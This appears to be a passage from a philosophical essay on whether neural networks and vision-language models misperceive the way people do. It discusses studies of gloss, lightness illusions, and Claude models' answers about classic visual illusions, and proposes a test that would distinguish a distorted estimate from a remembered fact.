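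People stop seeing the highlights in a picture as reflections when the highlights are shifted so that they no longer fit the bumps, but this shift didn't measurably change the unsupervised network's gloss values. The network uses some of the cues that mislead people but has no equivalent of people's check that highlights fit the bumps.

*Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026) used 3,888 pictures of objects in varied lighting. People adjusted a second object until it looked as glossy as the one in the picture. Their average settings correlated at only 0.52 with the true reflectance, but individual people agreed closely with one another, with a median correlation of 0.86. A large network trained on reflectance, with many extra pictures, correlated at about 0.9 with the true reflectance but below 0.5 with people's settings. A tiny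 network trained on people's settings correlated with them at 0.65. It slides one small filter, a bright blob crossed by diagonal streaks, over the picture and takes the strongest response.

Morimoto and colleagues conclude that people probably don't judge gloss by working out a surface's physical reflectance. Gloss perception could still be about reflectance, because a bright streak can be a simple clue to a shiny surface. But a correlation of 0.52 makes it less obvious that the human strategy "usually gets the world right", at least for pictures as varied as these. The tiny network is a weak candidate for misperception because, like a network trained on human labels, it learned to repeat people's mistakes.

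### Lightness illusions and the cues behind them

To explain lightness illusions, Corney and Lotto (2007) trained networks to predict the reflectance of surfaces in an artificial world with uneven light, in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy is susceptible to lightness illusions* (2025) reported that a network trained on true reflectance was susceptible to several classic illusions. But when Murray, Brainard and colleagues tested a similar network in *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception*, it did not account for several of the illusions people experience. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues found in *Color illusions also deceive CNNs for low-level vision tasks* that some networks' illusions were inconsistent with human ones.

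Even errors in the same direction can have different causes. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, gave people and a network the same task. Suppose a patch in the shade has a reflectance of 0.4, and four times as much light falls on a second patch. Someone with perfect constancy would set the second patch to 0.4 to match the first. Someone who matched only the light reaching the eye would set it to 0.1. If r is the chosen setting, the degree of constancy is:

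(log r − log 0.1) / (log 0.4 − log 0.1)

People averaged 0.32, which corresponds to a setting of about 0.16. The network averaged 0.79, or a setting of about 0.30. Both settings are too low, so people and the network erred in the same direction.

Flachot and colleagues then removed cues one at a time. Making the areas immediately around the two patches equally bright reduced people's constancy to 0.09 but hardly changed the network's. Removing the shadows on the floor made the network do much worse but hardly affected people's performance. The network's errors therefore have a consistent direction and depend on particular cues, though not the ones people rely on. Using shadows is a sensible way to estimate reflectance, so the network may misperceive, but not for the reasons that people do.

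The same experiments show that a strategy can succeed for reasons unrelated to vision. Some graphics programs leave more random noise in the shaded parts of a picture. Networks trained on such pictures reached a constancy of 0.97, apparently by using the noise to detect shade, which works only in a virtual world. Whether a network's strategy "usually gets the world right" can therefore depend on whether we mean the virtual world or the real one.

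In *Edge-based natural image reconstruction provides a unified account of many lightness illusions*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) trained networks to rebuild natural images from their edges. The training target was the image itself, and the explanation they offer for lightness illusions doesn't involve reflectance.

A distal target, then, is neither necessary nor sufficient for human-like errors. The networks trained to locate sounds had such a target and made human-like errors, but so did the unsupervised gloss network, which had no distal target. Networks trained on true reflectance, meanwhile, predicted people's judgements of gloss poorly. This makes it harder to infer the goal of human vision from its errors, since a system that only models images can make many of the same ones.

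A distal target does give us a reason to call a network's output wrong about something in the environment, as it did for the network that estimated the distance of boxes. But the unsupervised network was never scored on gloss. The researchers used a classifier to pick out the direction in its code that they called "gloss", and the network got a surface wrong only relative to that choice. Burge could reply that the code separates shiny surfaces from matte ones because gloss affects images in regular ways. That explains why the code carries information about gloss, but he would count carrying information, by itself, as only registration.

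### Asking a model how a figure looks

Researchers can study the question more directly with vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) switched off and on.

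Watanabe drew each of 25 classic illusions in three versions: the ordinary illusion, one that reversed the misleading elements (for instance, by exchanging the fins on the two Müller-Lyer lines), and a control that removed whatever causes the illusion. There were four drawings of each version, for a total of 300 images.

The models answered questions about every image at eight levels of instruction. At the lowest level, the prompt falsely stated that the normally shorter-looking line was longer. The next three levels were a neutral question about how the lines looked, a warning not to be fooled, and a question about which line was actually longer. The next three prompts told the models that the figure was an illusion, then what kind of illusion, then its name. The last prompt was: "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" With three wordings and 16 repetitions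 of each, the four settings produced 460,800 answers.

| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after being told the truth | Illusions (of 25) where the misleading elements affected the answers after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 6 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 14 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 13 |
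| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 16 |

Naming the illusion made no difference to the answers about appearance. Only the warning reduced them, especially when thinking was on.

The high percentages after the models were told the truth are partly due to the words "even so", which suggest an answer other than "same". The reversed images help to correct for this, because a model that always said "top" would choose the illusion's side on only half of the ordinary and reversed images combined. When Sonnet with thinking named a side, it chose the illusion's side 85 per cent of the time, and every time for the Müller-Lyer lines. Haiku without thinking chose the illusion's side only 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

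The false statement gave a similar result. Sonnet usually named the side that the prompt had falsely called larger on control images, but on the illusions it usually contradicted the prompt and named the side that people see as larger.

Results differed for five figures. The Kanizsa triangle consists of notched discs that seem to mark the corners of a triangle. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, people should no longer see a triangle, but the models reported one at least 90 per cent of the time. They also called plain circles a spiral, and said that two patterns moved or shimmered after Watanabe had removed the features that create those effects. For the fifth figure, the "rotating snakes", they said that the control rotated too. Sonnet with thinking did name, in 99 per cent of cases, the direction in which people would see the real illusion turn, but Haiku always gave the same direction.

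### What are the illusion answers about?

On one reading, the models have a perceptual state that is wrong about the lines, as people do on most accounts of the illusion. Watanabe's evidence is that the drawings were new, the answers followed the misleading elements when these were reversed, and the models kept giving the same answers after being told the truth, much as people still see the Müller-Lyer illusion after measuring the lines.

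Another explanation is that the models have learned how people describe such figures. Someone who knew the rule "the line with outward fins looks longer" and could see which line had them would give the illusion answer on both ordinary and reversed images, and would stick to it after being told that the lines were equal. The reversal therefore rules out a preference for one side but not knowledge of the rule. Results on the control images favour this explanation for the five figures, and in a preliminary check the models named the illusion and its typical answer in their reasoning summaries before answering. Watanabe says of the two explanations, "Our data cannot tell these apart."

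It is also possible that the illusion answers are errors only by the experimenter's standard, or not errors at all. If "which line looks longer?" means "which line looks longer to people?", then the illusion answer is correct. Only the physical question clearly asks about the lines themselves, and Sonnet almost never got it wrong. The clearest mistakes in the study are about the controls, such as the missing triangle, and these don't depend on the cues that mislead people.

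The answers about appearance meet the first two criteria for many figures, but there is no evidence that they meet the third. To meet it, the answer "top" would have to come from the process the models normally use to judge length, but when asked about length directly, the models answered "same".

Even the correct answers to the physical question may come from memory, because the lines in a famous illusion are nearly always equal. Watanabe included images with a real difference of 10 per cent, which the models mostly judged correctly, but only among the controls, which had no misleading elements. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, had already tested older models on images with both a real difference and misleading elements. In these "fake illusions", one circle or line really was larger.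 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 mostly gave the answers that suited the genuine illusion. On figures whose genuine versions they had answered perfectly, they got the actual sizes wrong more than 80 per cent of the time with the simplest prompt. The most common answer among 52 people was right every time.

### A test that would separate the readings

A better test would keep the fins and vary the real lengths in small steps, and the only question would be which line is actually longer. Suppose the line with inward fins is always 100 units long. The three rows below give the answers expected from an accurate estimate, from the remembered fact that the lines are equal, and from an estimate that overstates the length of the line with outward fins by about 9 per cent.

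| Source of the answer | Outward-finned line is 84 | 92 | 100 | 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | Inward | Inward | Same | Outward |
| Remembered fact | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Distorted estimate | Inward | Same | Outward | Outward |

Watanabe's experiment covers only the column for 100, where an accurate estimate and a remembered fact give the same answer. Watanabe's released drawing code can vary the lengths and the fins, so others could fill in the remaining columns.

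A model with a distorted estimate might still recognize the famous figure and correct its answer, so the test should also use unfamiliar figures. Researchers could invent new arrangements of lines, measure how much each one misleads people, and give them to a model before publishing anything about them. Knowing how people describe illusions would be little help with a figure that nobody has described. If the model's errors went in the same direction as people's and were larger for the figures that misled people more, a distorted estimate would be the better explanation.

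Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could then look for its length estimate. They would find a state that tracks the length of plain lines, check whether fins shift it, and replace it with the state from a plain line of the correct length. If this removed the illusion answer, and the model also used that state to compare plain lines or to judge whether a line would fit in a gap, the error would come from the model's ordinary way of judging length. The error would come from what the model had learned about illusions if the answer depended on a state that identifies the figure as a Müller-Lyer illusion.

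These experiments could distinguish a distorted estimate from learned knowledge. They could not by themselves rule out that the estimate is wrong only by the experimenter's standard. The state that shifts with the fins might represent the figure's overall extent rather than the line's length, as some people think human perception of the lines does. That reading would be harder to maintain if the model succeeded at several tasks when the state matched the line's length and failed when it matched the overall extent.
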